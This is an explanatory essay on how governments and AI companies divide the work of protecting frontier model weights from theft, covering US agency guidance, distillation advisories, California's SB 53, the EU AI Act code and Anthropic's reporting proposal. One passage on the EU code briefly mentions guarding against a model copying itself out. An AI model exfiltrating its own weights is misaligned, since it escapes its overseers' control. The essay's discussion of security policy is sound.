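The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. In April 2024, the center published its best-known guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, with CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in four other countries. The guide is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built. A short passage advises them to keep model weights in isolated storage and harden the interfaces that can reach them. This advice is also useful to frontier developers, which have the most to lose from weight theft, but the guide wasn't written for them. In May 2025, the center and its partners published a second guide on protecting the data used to train and run AI.

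CAISI has mostly tested models. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements let the government learn what a model can do and find weaknesses in its safeguards, but they don't involve inspecting where the company stores its weights. The institute's draft guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models, first released in July 2024, does have a section on managing the risk of model theft.

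The Action Plan's proposed information-sharing centre would also have had a different focus. Led by Homeland Security, it was to circulate warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The clearinghouse in Trump's June order has a similar audience. It coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, which would help a frontier developer about as much as it would help any other user of the same software.

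American agencies have given frontier developers their most specific advice on distillation. The joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the NSA, CISA and the FBI describes the attackers' methods and lists warning signs and countermeasures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies want developers to immediately detect unusual use, subtly degrade the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share more intelligence with one another and with cloud companies.

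Government agencies attribute distillation attacks, developers monitor their own customers, and rival developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum. No comparable division of labour is public for weight theft. The NSA may have written the guidance that Congress ordered and circulated it privately, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence that the work hasn't started.

### California, Britain and the European Union

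Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties. The federal government has imposed no such duty. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But developers choose the standard, so one that openly aims to stop only criminals can comply fully. The law may also face a federal challenge, since McDermott reports that Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to contest state AI laws.

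Britain has relied on advice. Its National Cyber Security Centre led international guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, which warn that attackers may copy a model by acquiring its weights or imitate it by querying it. In a separate paper that autumn, the government listed securing model weights among the practices it wanted from frontier developers. Its voluntary AI cyber security code of January 2025 is for companies that build or run any kind of AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute is best known for testing what models can do.

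The European Union goes furthest in law. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply. A provider that signs the code sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, external attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do soon.

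The code therefore leaves providers to judge the threat from states. A company whose model is exceptionally good at hacking would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from intelligence services. But a provider could accept that a state might attack and still argue about how strong an operation it must withstand. RAND distinguishes SL4 from SL5 by the strength of the operation, but the final code doesn't use that distinction.

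Under the code, signatories keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, check the backgrounds of staff who could read or change them, and guard against a model copying itself out. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers.

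The European code sets a public baseline that most leading developers have accepted, and it makes the companies responsible for defending their model weights. A consortium could have written a manual on how to meet that baseline, as industry groups do for other European rules. These measures are therefore evidence against the idea that companies were waiting for governments to act.

### What a state can do and what only the company can do

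Governments have abilities that no company can match. An intelligence agency may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory. The FBI can get a court order to tap a suspect's telephone, and it can arrest him. Federal investigators can compare a job applicant's foreign contacts with classified files, whereas an employer relies on references, public records and an interview. A government can also threaten the foreign state with sanctions or expel its diplomats.

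In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues from this that expecting commercial companies to hold off a determined state is "a recipe for failure". He compares leading developers to private nuclear facilities. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and a new kind of classification that treats the models as state secrets. He would present the cost as an investment shared by the government instead of a burden on the companies. He criticised the Action Plan for leaving too much to the companies' own incentives.

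Arnold also notes that the police and counter-espionage services often act after the damage is done. He cites a former FBI director's claim that the bureau was opening a new China-related investigation every 12 hours, and the indictment of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI technology from Google. Prosecution may deter future thefts, but it doesn't recover the stolen technology.

The companies control the defenses a thief would have to get past. They decide which engineers can read the weights, which suppliers to trust, how many copies to keep and whether to connect a research cluster to the internet. A government agency can recommend a two-person rule but can't operate it. Many of the necessary measures also require no secret knowledge, as RAND's SL3 list and the SL5 Task Force's draft show.

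Suppose that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at a frontier developer. The FBI may know only that he has met a suspected intelligence officer twice. His employer may know only, from its logs, that he has been reading files outside his project, which a curious researcher might do for innocent reasons. Neither would act on what it knows alone, but the two facts together are alarming. The law lets the FBI warn the company in many circumstances, and the company can call the FBI, but in either case someone has to decide that it is worth doing.

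Vetting shows how hard it would be to move the work to the state. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and frontier developers recruit researchers worldwide. A developer that required clearances for access to weights would have to exclude many of its best people or build a separate system for them. Trump's memorandum offers "assisting with personnel vetting", which could mean anything from advice on interview questions to checks against intelligence files.

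The government also has aims that compete with protecting weights. Trump wants the military to receive the newest models quickly, and Congress told the Pentagon to consider the drawbacks of slowing developers down. A company that isolated its weights as strictly as RAND recommends would release models more slowly and have less computing capacity to sell, including to the government.

### Calls for compulsion and for help

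A December 2026 Financial Times report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences brought out two views of what should change. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to" do it. According to Gupta, Brianna Rosen argued that the companies would need more from the government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. The experts in Newsit's account also wanted closer cooperation, because the government knows what foreign services can do.

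Governments can offer companies security help and also require them to meet a standard, as they already do in the defence industry. A company that must meet a standard has a reason to use free help, and a government that sets a standard against foreign spies has some obligation to explain what the spies can do. If governments only offer help, the decision stays with companies whose research slows when they add security. Requirements without help could lead companies to produce a great deal of paperwork aimed at the wrong attacks.

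Rosen was asking for things that Trump had told agencies to consider offering by early October. Either the partnerships hadn't begun, or they hadn't yet supplied enough to satisfy someone who had studied the companies' security. In its reply to the newspaper, Anthropic called for "continued" cooperation, which suggests there was already some contact, though it's unclear how much.

Six months earlier, in June, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework proposing legal duties of its own. It recommends that US law cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report any unauthorised removal of a model's weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it, or of learning facts that gave them reason to believe it had happened.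 The agency would pass the report to other federal bodies, and journalists couldn't obtain it under public records laws.

Anthropic's proposal has the same 15-day deadline as California's SB 53 but would cover more thefts. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report that a spy had quietly copied its model. Under the proposal, the theft itself would be reportable. This would also address a problem that has weakened voluntary sharing, because companies could no longer keep embarrassing thefts from the authorities, and reporting one would no longer make a company stand out as unusually candid.

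The reporting duty would work only if the company noticed an incident, and a developer with poor logs would have less to report than one with good logs. Anthropic's proposal would partly address this by requiring regular tests in which hired attackers try to breach the weights, the training systems and the company's defences against insiders. Developers would tell the agency what kinds of weakness the tests found and how far these had been fixed. Anthropic also supports trials in which government agencies run such tests themselves, drawing on some of what the state knows about real attacks.

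Anthropic also recommends that developers maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" and proportionate to the harm a breach would cause. Its introduction to the subject lists state actors among those who want the weights, but Anthropic doesn't propose that the programme be able to stop them. The agency could seek fines for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report an incident, but Anthropic does not list a fine for weak security. A company that described a poor programme honestly and reported the resulting theft on time might face no penalty for the weak security or the theft. Anthropic was probably unwilling to propose a law that it would immediately break.

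S.4656, a bill in the US Senate, would treat the theft or exfiltration of weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models under certain government contracts. House members had earlier proposed the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which concerns AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026, would give the AI Security Center further functions.

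### No agreed division

The table compares the main measures by who has to act, which attackers each one covers, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

| Measure | Who has to act | Attackers covered | If a company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 6601 | The NSA, by writing guidance | States | No penalty |
| Defence act, section 1513 | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors | Highly capable cyber attackers, insiders | It could lose Pentagon business once the rules apply |
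| Memorandum of June 2026 | Defence, energy and intelligence agencies, by offering help | Not graded | No penalty |
| White House accord | Six companies | None | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Internal and external parties, at a strength the developer chooses | Fines for not publishing or following its own framework |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most powerful models | Insiders, non-state outsiders, others the provider expects | Fines for breaking the act |
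| Anthropic's proposal | Large developers | External and insider threats | Fines for not reporting a theft, none listed for weak security |

Governments name states as attackers only where an agency has the duty and companies take part voluntarily. Where companies do have a duty, someone other than the government mostly decides how strong an attacker they must be able to stop. The Pentagon's framework could become the exception, but only for its contractors.

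Governments and companies therefore seem to leave the defence of model weights partly to each other. American officials have said since 2024 that they will help, but they have treated the defence itself as the companies' responsibility. The companies accepted that responsibility in 2023, and the consortia have not passed it to governments in their documents. CoSAI's founders included model theft in the project's scope, and the organisations whose work they promised not to duplicate were industry and standards bodies.

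The timing also counts against this explanation. Congress didn't ask the NSA for guidance on state theft until December 2025, and Trump didn't offer partnerships until June 2026. By then CoSAI had been publishing for a year, and two years had passed since the Frontier Model Forum's only brief on protecting weights. Members who stayed silent because they thought the government was handling the subject would have had only the 2024 memorandum to rely on, in which the government promised to warn them about attackers.

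Deference to government may explain more of the consortia's reticence from now on. A developer with access to classified NSA guidance and federal help with vetting would have good reason to discuss state attackers with the government rather than with 45 partner companies in a public repository. It would still have no such reason to avoid discussing the ordinary measures at SL2 and SL3, which governments have consistently left to the companies.
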